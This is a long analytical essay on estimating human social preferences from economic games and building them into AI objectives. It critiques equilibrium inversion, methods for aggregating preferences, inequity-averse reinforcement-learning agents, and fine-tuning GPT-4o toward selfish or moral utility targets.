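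A monopolist with altruism weight a gets utility abq + p − cq² from each patient, where q is quality, p is the price, and b and c set the patient's benefit and the doctor's cost. Utility is highest when ab − 2cq = 0, so a = 2cq/b. With competitors, the calculation also includes the profit from attracting patients and the likely choices of the other doctors. Byambadalai and colleagues assumed that people's beliefs about those choices were correct and solved the equilibrium conditions for a. The table gives the results for one of the eight combinations of price, cost and benefit (p = 10, c = 0.075, b = 1).

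| | Average quality | Average altruism weight |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 4.15 | 0.62 |
| Two doctors | 7.98 | −0.19 |
| Four doctors | 8.31 | −0.36 |

As competition increased, quality rose and estimated altruism fell in all eight combinations. Byambadalai and colleagues conclude that competition made people less altruistic but gave them such a strong incentive to attract patients that quality improved anyway. If so, an altruism weight estimated under monopoly would be badly wrong in a competitive market.

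The negative weights suggest a different problem. Taken literally, they mean that the average doctor disliked helping patients. The weights were negative in seven of the eight combinations with two doctors and in all eight with four. They result from assuming that doctors have correct beliefs about each other's choices. Suppose two doctors both choose a quality of 8. Each treats 50 patients at a profit of 5.2, for a total of 260. If one raised her quality to 9, she would attract 73 patients at a profit of about 3.9, for a total of 287. Even a selfish doctor should do this, so choosing 8 produces a negative estimated weight on patients' benefit.

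A slightly mistaken guess about the competitor would explain it just as well. A selfish doctor who expected the other to choose 7 would choose 8, and so would a doctor with an altruism weight of 0.3 who expected the other to choose 6. Subjects had a calculator for working out the consequences of any pair of choices, but they had to guess the other doctor's choice and did not see the results of individual games. Byambadalai and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume equilibrium play and could not check the assumption.

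The estimates also vary within the monopoly, where beliefs about competitors play no part. The average estimated altruism weight ranged from 0.62 to 1.81 across the eight combinations. Much of this variation comes from changes in the patient's benefit. At the same price and cost as in the table, halving the benefit from 1 to 0.5 left average quality almost unchanged, at 4.17 instead of 4.15. Since a = 2cq/b, the estimated weight doubled, from 0.62 to 1.25. An altruist with a fixed weight would have halved her quality. These people seem to have had in mind a decent standard of care, or an amount of profit to give up, which the formula converts into an altruism weight that changes with b.

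The experiment shows that this estimate is unstable across institutions, but not that competition changes what people value. Other research on markets is divided. Byambadalai and colleagues cite experiments in which market trading made people less concerned about harming others, and a more recent study that attributes such effects to repeated play instead.

### Who is on the other side

Most of these experiments pair university students with each other, and results from a wider range of people differ a good deal. Bruhin and colleagues found no type of participant who disliked both having more than the other person and having less, but they cite a survey of 3,500 people in Germany in which about two thirds disliked both. They also cite evidence that spiteful preferences are more common among members of higher castes in India.

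Differences between societies can be larger still. Henrich and colleagues (2001), in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, reported ultimatum games from 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26% to 58% of the money. Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets, although describing a choice as a sale made people in Toulouse more selfish. Neither result shows that markets in general make people selfish, because living with markets for years is different from reading the word "Sell".

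Combining many studies gives a more precise average but does not remove these differences. In *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) collected 85 estimates of the Fehr–Schmidt parameters from 26 articles. The average was about 0.43 for envy and 0.29 for guilt. The estimates varied a great deal between studies and between individuals, and they depended on who the subjects were. The averages are a sensible starting point for a researcher who knows nothing else about a group, but an engineer can't treat them as constants of human nature.

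People also adapt to the partners they meet. In an experiment that Smith and Wilson describe, groups of 16 played a trust game for 20 rounds. After each round, the experimenters secretly matched the most cooperative first movers with the most cooperative second movers in some groups, and matched people at random in others. Both kinds of group cooperated about equally often in the first five rounds. By the last five, first movers in the sorted groups cooperated almost twice as often as those in the random groups, and second movers about 1.6 times as often. First-round choices still predicted later behaviour in both kinds of group, so people had lasting tendencies, though experience changed how they acted on them.

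For AI, the obvious question is whether people treat a machine as they would another person. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*. In some of their games, ChatGPT made the decision on behalf of the other player, who still received the money. When the AI decided instead of the person, the rate of trust fell from 0.73 to 0.62 and the rate of cooperation fell from 0.57 to 0.49.

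A person's money was at stake either way, so a fixed weight on that person's payoff cannot explain the difference by itself. Expectations might explain the lower trust, since someone who thinks an AI is less likely to return money has a selfish reason not to trust it. But second movers also repaid less, and they had no decision left to predict. This suggests that people felt differently about how they should respond. That fits the results on forced passes, because if a person's AI chose to trust you, the person has arguably not done you a kindness.

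The proposal to build human values into machines uses estimates from experiments in which people dealt with other people. A trading algorithm or robot petrol station with those values would face customers who knew they were dealing with a machine, and who might treat it less generously than the participants treated each other.

### Can a better formula restore stability?

The simplest fix is to let the parameters depend on the context, with one guilt parameter for neutral instructions and another for markets. This describes the evidence accurately and may be enough for a machine that does one job in one setting, but it doesn't help with settings nobody has tested. If every new context needs its own experiment, the estimate describes behaviour in that context rather than a value people hold across contexts.

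Capraro and colleagues favour a more radical change, in which people have preferences over descriptions of a situation. In a language-based game, a player's utility can depend on any statement in a chosen language, including statements about what the players do, what they believe, and how someone has described the options. Such games can represent all the wording effects above, but their equilibria are much harder to calculate.

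One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets nothing. The players also dislike confirming low expectations, so a player who defects when the other was certain she would loses 6. If both are certain to defect, and both know it, each gets 1 − 6 = −5 and would do better by cooperating. If both are certain to cooperate, and both know it, the penalty doesn't apply and each would do better by defecting. Randomising does not help, because the penalty disappears as soon as the other player is unsure, which makes defecting better again. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium, and a researcher who assumed one to solve for the players' values would be relying on a false assumption.

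Social norms offer a more practical repair. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber proposed a utility with two parts, the value of the money and a weight γ multiplied by how socially appropriate the action is. They measured appropriateness separately, by asking people to rate each action and paying them if their rating matched the most common one. In the trust game, the action bonus then becomes

K = γ × (appropriateness of repaying − appropriateness of keeping)

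The bonus K can change with the circumstances while γ stays the same. Suppose γ is $10 and people rate actions from −1 to 1. If repaying scores 0.9 and keeping scores −0.7, K is $16, so the second mover repays even though it costs her $15. If a forced pass changes the scores to 0.5 and 0.1, K falls to $4, so she keeps the money.

This approach is falsifiable, unlike fitting a separate parameter for each context. A researcher can estimate γ in one version of a game, ask a different group to rate how appropriate the actions are in another version, and use both to predict what people will do in that second version. The existing evidence is encouraging. Krupka and Weber found that people consider giving nothing much less inappropriate when the dictator could have taken money, which would explain List's result.

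Some evidence also indicates that γ reflects a lasting difference between people. Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov had participants walk a figure across a screen past five red lights, losing money for every second they waited. Those who waited longer also gave more in dictator and public goods games, and tended to demand more before accepting an ultimatum offer. Waiting at the lights protected nobody, so willingness to follow a rule seems to explain some of what the other formulas count as altruism or envy.

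Norms also complicate the estimate, because what people think is right can differ from what they think others approve of. Capraro and colleagues give the example of a vegan who knows that most people see nothing wrong with buying a steak. When one experiment set people's own moral judgement against what others usually did, people tended to follow their own judgement. A researcher may therefore need to measure both, and to collect new ratings for each new setting.

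The meaning of the estimate also changes. A high γ means that someone is willing to give up money to do what is considered appropriate. It could be equally high for a person who follows a norm of generosity and a person who follows a norm of revenge. If γ is the stable part of social preferences, most of what we ordinarily call someone's values will be in the appropriateness ratings, which vary across situations and societies.

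## Choosing whose value to use and writing it into an objective

Even with a stable estimate of how people behave, a designer has to decide whether a machine should behave the same way. Wang and colleagues describe people's departures from rational play as "exactly the ethical behavior or the goodness of human being". But people depart from selfish play when they pay to reduce a stranger's income as well as when they pay to raise it, and also when they are confused or worried about being watched. Equilibrium inversion converts all of these departures into bonuses in dollars, with no test for which bonuses deserve copying.

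### Behaviour as evidence of values

There is a reasonable case for starting from behaviour, because choices in these games cost players money and so are harder to fake than statements of principle. A utility function with only two or three parameters can also guide a machine in situations nobody thought to list.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the broader view behind this "preferentist". On this view, people roughly maximise a utility function, rational agents maximise expected utility, and an aligned AI satisfies one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many. The paper objects that expected utility theory covers only how an agent should pursue what it already prefers. The theory has no standard for judging a preference unacceptable, so a negative altruism weight is as legitimate an input as a positive one.

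Their other main objection is that preferences learned in one context may generalise poorly, because people construct preferences from reasons and the same choice can have several. A second mover may repay out of gratitude, honesty or fear of disapproval, and each would lead her to act differently in a new situation. A machine that learns only that she repaid has little basis for predicting which of her later choices she would endorse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still think that preferences learned in one context can guide a machine with a narrow job in that context. They treat elicited preferences as information about what people care about, and it seems right to treat laboratory estimates the same way.

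Alignment researchers often skip this step. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% did not specify whose values they meant. The sample leans towards preferences because the researchers started from four well-known papers, mostly about training on human feedback, and collected later papers that cited them. The coding was also uncertain. Annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, and their agreement across all the questions in the published table averages about 70%, although Smart and colleagues report around 85%. Wang and colleagues do better than most because they give a definition, but they don't explain why the values of 98 pairs of experimental subjects should apply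 to a petrol station.

### Combining people who disagree

The simplest way to represent many people is to average their parameters, but the average may describe nobody. Suppose half of a population is selfish and the other half has an altruism weight of 0.8. The altruists give up $1 whenever a stranger would gain more than $1.25, and the selfish people never do. A machine with the average weight of 0.4 gives up $1 only when the stranger would gain more than $2.50. It would therefore act differently from the altruists if the stranger would gain $2, and differently from the selfish people if the stranger would gain $3.

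A machine could instead give half the time, but then its treatment of each customer would depend on a coin toss.

The usual theoretical argument for combining preferences is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that every person and the machine satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory and share the same beliefs, and that the machine prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Its utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

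U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem does not determine how much weight each person's utility should get. Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal, since someone who did not know which person they would become should assign the same probability to becoming each one. Equal weights are meaningful only if we can compare one person's utility with another's, and people's choices do not put their utilities on a common scale.

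Social preferences cause a further problem. Suppose Ann puts a weight of 0.4 on Bob's money and Bob puts −0.3 on Ann's. Ann's utility is π_A + 0.4π_B and Bob's is π_B − 0.3π_A. Adding them gives

0.7π_A + 1.4π_B

A machine that maximised this sum would value a dollar for Bob twice as much as a dollar for Ann, because she is kind and he is spiteful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish a person's welfare preferences, which concern only how things go for that person, from judgements that take everything into account. Adding up only the welfare preferences gives π_A + π_B, which treats Ann and Bob equally. But it removes from the objective the social preferences that the experiments were designed to measure.

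Developers who train a model on pooled comparisons also choose a rule for combining people's preferences, often without meaning to. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a proof that the standard method implicitly uses the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for every option ranked below it. Suppose 60 people rank keeping some money above splitting it, and splitting it above giving it all away. Another 40 rank splitting first, giving it all away second and keeping it last. Splitting wins with 140 points, against 120 for keeping and 40 for giving it all away. Without the option of giving it all away, which no one ranked first, keeping would have won by 60 to 40 and the machine would have acted differently.

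Pooling also loses the conditions that people attach to their preferences. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that people often want an AI to do something only on request, or only for users of a suitable age, and that binary comparisons do not capture this. The main obstacle to combining preferences differently is choosing a rule rather than calculating its result. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that, in a common simplified setting, maximising total welfare is a linear optimisation problem, and that the same approach works for other social objectives. Halpern and Micha (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey conditions under which existing methods provably violate desirable properties of collective choice. These results help a designer see what each rule does before choosing one.

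Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected negotiate standards for each role a machine performs, as societies do with the rules of the road. People with different values can often agree that a delivery robot should give way, even if they could never agree on how much a minute of a stranger's time is worth. Where actual agreement is too slow or costly, they suggest using the norms that people would hypothetically agree to. Predicting such an agreement requires evidence about what people find acceptable, so experiments would still inform the negotiation, but they would not set the value of a stranger's time.

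### Four rules for the bridge

The narrow-bridge game shows what different objectives make a machine do. In each cell, the machine's payoff comes first and the person's second.

| | Person waits | Person passes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine waits | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Machine passes | 1, −1 | −2, −2 |

Wang and colleagues consider four rules for a machine: put the person's payoff first, maximise the total, give the person's payoff extra weight, or add a bonus K for waiting. Under most of them, the machine's action depends on h, the probability that the person passes.

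The indifference condition for the action bonus, rewritten in terms of h, means that the machine waits when

K ≥ 2 − 3h

If the person is certain to wait, K has to be at least 2. If the person passes two thirds of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium without a bonus, any positive K is enough.

Extra weight on the person's payoff works differently. Let a be this weight, so the machine maximises its own payoff plus a times the person's. Waiting instead of passing changes this by

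3h(1 + a) − 2

so the machine waits when h is at least 2/[3(1 + a)]. Wang and colleagues claim that waiting is the solution for any weight above 1. But if the person is certain to wait, h is zero and no weight is large enough. The person gets −1 whatever the machine does, so the weight multiplies the same number on both sides, and the machine passes because that earns it 1 instead of −1.

| Rule | Machine waits if h is | If the person is certain to wait | If the person passes one time in four |
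|---|---|---|---|
| Person first | Above 0 | Indifferent | Waits |
| Greatest total | At least 1/3 | Passes | Passes |
| Double weight on the person (a = 2) | At least 2/9 | Passes | Waits |
| Bonus of 1.5 for waiting | At least 1/6 | Passes | Waits |
| Unlimited bonus for waiting | Anything | Waits | Waits |

The claim is correct if the machine commits to a move first and the person can see it. The person then does best by passing if the machine waits and waiting if the machine passes. The machine's weighted payoff is a − 1 if it waits and 1 − a if it passes, so it waits whenever a is above 1. If both choose at once, "machine waits, person passes" and "machine passes, person waits" are both Nash equilibria at any positive weight. Besides the objective, a designer therefore has to specify either who moves first or what the machine should expect the person to do.

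Passing in front of someone who is waiting also seems sensible. The machine with an unlimited bonus stands still, and if the person also waits, neither ever crosses.

Experiments are well suited to estimating h, which is a fact about how people behave around such machines, whereas the weight a and the bonus K are decisions about how the machine should treat people.

### How much is $7 on a bridge?

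Wang and colleagues suggest that values from the trust game could be transferred to an AI in similar games. To apply their $7 estimate to the bridge payoffs, an engineer would first have to decide how many dollars one point is worth, because the payoffs are plain numbers and a note under the proposal's table reads "unit of reward is ignored".

| Value of one point | $7 in points | Machine waits if h is | $15 in points | Machine waits if h is |
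|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 7 | Anything | 15 | Anything |
| $10 | 0.7 | At least 0.43 | 1.5 | At least 0.17 |
| $100 | 0.07 | At least 0.64 | 0.15 | At least 0.62 |

At $1 a point, the robot always gives way. At $100 a point, it behaves almost exactly like a selfish robot, which waits when h is at least 0.67. The choice of scale matters far more than correcting the estimate from $7 to $15.

Matching the scales would make the arithmetic meaningful but would not justify applying the trust-game estimate to the robot. The second mover in the trust game repays someone who took a risk for her, whereas the person on the bridge has done nothing for the robot.

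An altruism weight avoids the currency problem because it is a ratio between one person's payoff and another's, but the designer still has to choose whose payoff replaces the machine's own. A robot loses nothing by waiting, so the −1 must be a loss to its owner or a number the designer made up. If a petrol station's robot puts a weight of 0.4 on its customers' money, it trades their money off against the station owner's, whereas the 0.4 came from students who were weighing strangers' payoffs against their own.

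### Social preferences as reward terms

The most direct way to give a learning agent a social preference is to add it to the agent's reward. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that bring more reward. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) added the Fehr–Schmidt formula to the rewards of such agents. Because the agents earn rewards at different times, the formula compares running totals in which older rewards count for less and less.

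Groups of five agents played two games in which they collected apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river. Guilt solved this problem, with two agents in each group regularly cleaning, but envy did not help. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many in one place. Envy worked better here, and even one envious agent could protect the apples by fining those who took too many. Each fine took 50 points from the target and 1 from the agent who imposed it.

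Hughes and colleagues chose the parameters by trying a range of values, and got their strongest results with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. The averages from human experiments in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis are about 0.43 for envy and 0.29 for guilt. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the agents incur the penalty at every step. If a lead fades by 5% per step, the guilt penalties for getting one apple ahead of everybody add up to about 20 times 0.05, which cancels the whole value of the apple. Using the human figure of 0.29 would make the total penalty nearly six times as large.

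The guilty agents were also easy to exploit, and cooperation in Cleanup required every agent in the group to be of this type. Copying the mix of types found in people could therefore undo the benefit.

The agents of Hughes and colleagues could read each other's rewards, but a robot cannot read a person's. To avoid relying on this, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, had each agent learn what it finds rewarding and use that to judge how well the others were doing. The agents learned to cooperate in all three games tested. In a version of Cleanup, inequity-averse agents using this method produced more than agents that saw the true rewards, and the worst-off agent got more than twice as much. The method works best when everybody wants the same things. When they do not, the agent estimates how much it would like to be in the other's place, which may be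 a poor guide to how a person feels about waiting on a bridge.

Comparing rewards also goes wrong when agents start from different positions. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner serves five extra years whatever happens, because of an earlier conviction. Without the extra years, two cooperators get one year each, and a prisoner who defects on a cooperator goes free while the other gets three. A guilt weight above one third then stops a prisoner from defecting on a cooperator. With the extra years, the disadvantaged prisoner always serves longer than the other, so guilt never applies to him. Defecting on a cooperator shortens his sentence from six years to five and narrows the gap from five years to two, so envy gives him another reason to defect.

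Demir and colleagues rescale each agent's reward to the range between its worst and best outcomes before comparing agents. Two cooperating prisoners then count as equally well off. Agents in their experiments learned to cooperate faster with this rescaling, but it treats one year in prison and six years as equal outcomes. That may be right for judging how cooperatively each prisoner behaved, but it is hard to accept as a measure of how they fared.

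*Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (Mehta and Shah, 2026) is a rare attempt to measure a weight in people and use it in a machine. It used data from 40 people who chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes on behalf of a partner as well, and regularly rated their happiness from 0 to 100. Mehta and Shah estimated how much more participants' happiness fell after a partner's bad result when the participant, rather than the partner, had made the choice. The estimate was 1.118 points, with a standard error of 7.39, so the 95% interval runs from about −13 to 16.

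They then trained agents to play a similar game. When an agent chose the lottery, they subtracted 1.118 times the partner's shortfall from its reward. These agents chose the safe option 45.9% of the time, close to the human rate of 48.4%. The rate was 39.8% with a weight of 1 and 15.0% with a weight of 0.5.

The match is less impressive than it looks because the weight was estimated in points of happiness per bad result but used as units of one player's payoff per unit of another's. If participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same feelings would have given a weight of about 0.11, and the agents would have been close to selfish. Participants may also have played safe because they disliked risk, and the agents' reward does not include risk aversion. The experiment shows that a weight of about 1.1 reproduces the human rate in this game, but trying different weights could have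 shown the same thing.

### Choosing the level of altruism

Designers can also learn what people want for themselves and then choose separately how much weight the machine gives those wants. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* tests this in its simulated kitchen. The selfish or hostile chefs had different rewards of their own (for cooking, delivering or both). After inferring these rewards from the chefs' behaviour, the researchers replaced one chef with an AI partner. The partner's reward was the inferred reward of the chef it replaced, plus the other chef's inferred reward multiplied by a weight that the researchers set to values from −8 to 8.

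After the method had observed the chefs in several pairings, the AI partner behaved almost exactly like one given the true rewards. It could also be much kinder than any of the chefs it had learned from. With MAMQL, an existing method, increasing the partner's altruism did not help the other chef and sometimes made things worse. MAMQL had not properly separated what each chef wanted from how each felt about the others, so the AI put its effort into providing the wrong things.

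This approach has an advantage over copying human altruism, because it uses behaviour to infer what people want and leaves the moral question of how much weight to give those wants to people who can defend their answer. A machine that learns from a hostile workforce therefore need not be hostile. With real people instead of simulated chefs, the designer would also need to know that they would stand by the inferred wants, since a machine with a weight of 8 would act strongly on a mistaken one.

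### Would people choose a moral machine?

If people can choose between machines, a designer also has to consider who will want the cooperative one. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models this choice mathematically. Each person picks an AI to play a prisoner's dilemma against a stranger's AI. The "moral" AI can only cooperate, which has the same effect as an unlimited bonus for cooperating. The unconstrained AI can cooperate or defect. Before play begins, each person sees which AI the other picked.

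Some people are selfish, and the others are conditional cooperators, who get an extra benefit when both sides cooperate. Nobody can see which type a stranger is. In Ao and Wu's illustration, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The extra benefit for conditional cooperators is also 3. Without a moral AI, conditional cooperators will cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population, and otherwise everybody defects.

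A moral AI lets a conditional cooperator prove that she will cooperate. Suppose nobody else uses one. Against another conditional cooperator, it turns mutual defection into mutual cooperation, raising her utility from 1 to 6. Against a selfish person it costs her 1, because she gets nothing instead of 1. If conditional cooperators are a share x of the population, she gains from adopting it when

5x > 1 − x

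or when x is above one sixth. Moral AI can therefore produce cooperation in populations where between a sixth and a half of people are conditional cooperators, which could not happen without it.

Suppose the share is 40%. In equilibrium, 70% of the conditional cooperators adopt the moral AI, and the average money payoffs are as follows.

| Person | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Anyone, if moral AI does not exist | 1.00 |
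| Conditional cooperator with moral AI | 1.20 |
| Conditional cooperator with unconstrained AI | 1.56 |
| Selfish person with unconstrained AI | 2.12 |

Everyone earns more than before, but selfish people gain the most because they can exploit anyone whose AI must cooperate. Ao and Wu assume that types who earn more become more common over time. The share of conditional cooperators then falls towards one sixth, where adopting the moral AI stops being worthwhile and its use dies out. Everybody defects again, and fewer conditional cooperators remain than if the technology had never existed.

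They also vary how the technology works. If people see the other side's AI only 80% of the time, commitment is less useful and adoption stops at a share of about 21%. If the restriction fails 10% of the time, adoption continues until the share is about 16%, because users keep most of the benefit of commitment and can occasionally defect.

The model illustrates a risk of unconditional cooperation, but it is not based on data. It makes the strong assumption that preferences spread according to how much money they earn, which is especially doubtful over the short life of a commercial product. The moral AI is also unusually vulnerable because it cannot cooperate with other moral AIs while defecting against the rest. Still, Hughes and colleagues' guilty agents had the same weakness, and so would the robot that always waits, since people who knew it would wait would have no reason to let it pass.

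Letting people refuse to deal with a stranger after seeing the stranger's AI can remove the problem. In one equilibrium, both types adopt the moral AI and turn away anyone who hasn't, so selfish people have to cooperate to do business. Both types then earn 3. But there are still other equilibria in which selfish people earn more, so a right to refuse protects cooperators only if enough people use it.

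## Training a language model on a chosen preference and testing it

Designers can also try to give a chosen preference to a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The model already has habits from earlier training, so they first measure how it behaves. Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, did this with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. They had it play the 18 games that van Leeuwen and Alger had used with people, then fitted the same utility formula to its choices. Next, they trained it on examples generated from a utility they had chosen and fitted the formula again.

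### How GPT-4o played

GPT-4o played all 18 games in each of 50 sessions. Every game was a separate conversation, so the model had no access to earlier games. It gave its choices in both roles and predicted those of other participants. Lu and colleagues also tested o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI models that reason through a problem before answering. The table gives averages over the six versions of each game.

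| Choice | People | GPT-4o | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first in the prisoner's dilemma | 30% | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| Cooperate after the other player cooperates | 31% | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Cooperate after the other player defects | 6% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Invest in the trust game | 44% | 97% | 0% | 1% |
| Repay in the trust game | 33% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Propose an equal split | 51% | 96% | 2% | 1% |
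| Accept an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4o cooperated far more than people did, and its choices depended much less on the payoffs. Between 18% and 51% of people repaid, depending on the trust game, compared with 86% to 100% for GPT-4o. The two reasoning models played almost exactly as a selfish player would.

The models o3-mini and o4-mini may have played selfishly because their prompt told them to make decisions based on what they thought would maximise their points. The instructions for people gave similar advice about their guesses, but not about their choices in the games.

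Lu and colleagues checked GPT-4o's results by giving it the original human instructions, and they describe its behaviour as similar. Most of the rates stayed about the same, but the rate of cooperating after a defection rose from 2% to 95%. The trust game prompt printed in their appendix is also inconsistent. It first states that "left" ends the game, then lists the payoffs as if "right" did. If the models saw this version, their answers in that game are hard to interpret.

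A more basic difference is that people who repaid took home less money, whereas the models' points had only a hypothetical value of 50 cents each. Raising this value to $5,000 made little difference to GPT-4o's choices. These choices are evidence of how it responds to a description of a game, but they do not show that it would give anything up.

*What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve study by Cook, Kazinnik, Modig and Palmer (2026), also found that models' generosity depends on how a game is described. The researchers had language models divide money in games similar to the dictator game. Most models favoured equal splits, and the fitted Fehr–Schmidt parameters implied a stronger dislike of inequality than in comparable experiments with people. When the researchers hid the social context, the models' choices moved towards maximising their own payoffs.

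The models that Lu and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o and o3-mini behaved in nearly opposite ways, so there is little reason to expect the estimates for either to hold for the models in use at the end of 2026.

### Two sets of estimates for one model

Lu and colleagues estimated parameters for envy, guilt, universalisation and noise from GPT-4o's choices and stated beliefs. Their noise scale, λ, is written μ in the table, as before, and a smaller value means the choices are less random. The last column comes from a separate run, which the same researchers (Chen, Lu and Hansen) present in a set of slides, *Large Language Model Agents as Machini Moralis*. Standard errors are in brackets.

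| | People | GPT-4o, February 2026 version of the paper | GPT-4o, slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envy α | 0.16 (0.01) | 0.035 (0.005) | 0.18 (0.09) |
| Guilt β | 0.24 (0.02) | 0.61 (0.01) | 0.67 (0.08) |
| Universalisation κ | 0.10 (0.01) | 0.054 (0.014) | 0.03 (0.09) |
| Noise μ, in points | 7.2 (0.5) | 1.8 (0.1) | 5.1 (1.4) |

*AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, a later policy paper by the same researchers (Chen, Hansen and Lu), reports guilt of 0.67, envy of 0.18 and a κ statistically indistinguishable from zero. It does not explain why these figures differ from those in the February version. They match the figures in the slides, so they probably come from the same run, although the policy paper describes 50 sessions and the slides 100.

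The standard errors in the slides are so large that the two sets of preference estimates are statistically compatible. Only the noise estimates clearly differ. The conclusions still change, because GPT-4o's estimated envy is about the same as people's in the policy paper but less than a quarter of people's in the February version.

The small standard errors in the February version are not very reassuring. Lu and colleagues calculated them by resampling GPT-4o's answers to one set of prompts, so the standard errors leave out any effect of the prompts' wording.

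The strength of a model's preference is also hard to estimate when the model nearly always cooperates. In the most demanding act of cooperation in the 18 games, the second mover gives up 45 points to close an 80-point gap, so any guilt parameter above 45/80, or 0.56, is enough to explain it. GPT-4o cooperated 90% of the time even there. The estimate of 0.61 is only slightly above this minimum, and the evidence against a much higher value comes largely from GPT-4o's occasional failures to cooperate.

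Lu and colleagues call the parameters "pseudo-true values", meaning the values that best describe the behaviour under the assumed formula, whether or not that formula is right. They do not claim to have found the model's real preferences, and they suggest that GPT-4o may be following a fixed rule of cooperating whenever possible.

### Writing the training examples

Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. They made one version meant to be selfish, with envy, guilt and universalisation all set to zero, and another meant to follow the homo moralis formula, with κ set to 0.5 and no envy or guilt.

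This moral target came from theory. The estimate of κ for people was 0.10, and they also showed some envy and guilt, so a model that matched the target perfectly would not have had human preferences. The training used human data only to set beliefs about how other players would act. In every example, the assumed rates of cooperation are 33% for first movers, 28% for second movers after cooperation and 11% for second movers after a defection. These are roughly the average rates at which people cooperated or expected others to.

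Each version learned from 400 examples, all of them sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. An example described the game and then gave the reasoning and the best plan. In one, mutual cooperation pays each player 81 and mutual defection pays each 38, while a lone defector gets 90 and leaves the other with 34. A selfish second mover defects either way, since 90 beats 81 and 38 beats 34. For a selfish first mover, the expected payoffs are:

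Cooperate: 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2

Defect: 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7

The selfish plan is to cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second. Under the homo moralis formula, the best plan for the same payoffs is to cooperate when moving first and, when moving second, to return cooperation and defect after a defection. If everybody followed this plan, each player would get 81, compared with an average of 62 under the selfish plan. With κ at 0.5, the moral plan has a utility of 65.3 and the selfish plan 56.6.

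For 320 of the 400 examples, the researchers chose payoffs for which altruism or a dislike of inequality would have led to a different plan. This was sensible, because otherwise the model could have given the right answers by learning to be generous in general. However, the printed template for the moral examples contains a mistake. Its rule for replying to a defection counts the benefit of universal cooperation even when the player's own plan would never lead to that situation. In the example above, the rule recommends cooperating after a defection, which is not the best plan. The trained model rarely did this, so the final answers in the examples may have been right even if some of the reasoning was not.

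Other researchers put the chosen values into a reward instead of worked examples. *Moral Intrinsic Rewards for Automated Alignment of LLM Agents* describes using reinforcement learning to train a language model to maximise reward functions that explicitly encode moral values.

### Did the training reach its targets?

Lu and colleagues had both versions play the 18 games and fitted the formula again.

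| | Selfish target | Selfish model | Moral target | Moral model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy α | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Guilt β | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Universalisation κ | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

The moral model's κ came fairly close to its target, but training removed less than half of the guilt estimated for GPT-4o. The selfish model's κ moved away from its target, rising from 0.05 to 0.17. Taken literally, the estimates imply that the model trained to be selfish shows about as much guilt as people do and gives more weight to universalisation than they do.

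As second mover, GPT-4o had returned cooperation 98% of the time. The model trained to be selfish never did, which is correct for a selfish player. But it always cooperated as first mover, even when its stated beliefs made this a bad choice. In one game, based on those beliefs, it could expect an average of 27.5 points for cooperating and about 50 for defecting. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training set contained too many cases in which cooperating first was the best choice.

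Both models did worse in games that were not in the training set. The selfish model repaid in 55% of trust games, though a selfish player never would. The moral model always repaid in a game where repaying gave each player 50 points and keeping gave the model 90 and the other player 10. Repaying does not change the total in this game, as in the original trust game with $40 at stake, so a player following the homo moralis formula would keep the points.

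The trained models did worst in the ultimatum game. When a responder could accept 15 points or reject the offer and get 10, accepting was the better choice under both formulas, but the selfish model always rejected the offer and the moral model accepted only 2% of the time. GPT-4o had accepted 54% of these offers before the training, and 81% of people accepted them.

Wording again affected the results when Lu and colleagues tested versions without "identity cues", the wording that tells the agent what kind of decision-maker it is. Without these cues, the selfish model repaid in 9% of trust games instead of 55%. In the game with 50 points each, the moral model repaid 16% of the time instead of always. These results are much closer to the targets. Lu and colleagues describe the effect of the cues as limited, but it is larger than many of the effects of the training.

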